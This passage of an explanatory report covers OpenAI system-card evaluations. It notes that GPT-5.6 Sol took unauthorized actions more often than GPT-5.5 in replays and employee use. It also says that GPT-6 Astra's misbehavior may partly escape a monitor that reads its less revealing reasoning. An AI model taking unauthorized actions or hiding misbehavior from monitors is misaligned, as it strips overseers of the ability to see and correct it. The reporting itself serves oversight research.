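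According to the July card, OpenAI could not fairly compare its April forecasts with what happened because it had changed its software too much. It promised to prioritize such checks. It had more success checking forecasts for coding work inside the company. Replays suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would take serious unauthorized actions more often than GPT-5.5, and monitoring of employees' real use found an increase of similar size.

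Forecasts for ordinary ChatGPT conversations have since become harder to find. The safety and alignment sections of September's GPT-6 Astra system card contain none, nor do the model-safety sections listed in two OpenAI documents from October, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

The Astra card includes a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks. A monitor flagged serious misbehavior in 34 of Astra's replays and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The reduction was slightly larger when OpenAI excluded tasks where either model's reasoning showed awareness of a test, so expressed awareness does not explain it. But the monitor relies on the model's written reasoning, and according to the card, Astra's reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information. Some of the apparent improvement could therefore come from misbehavior the monitor missed.
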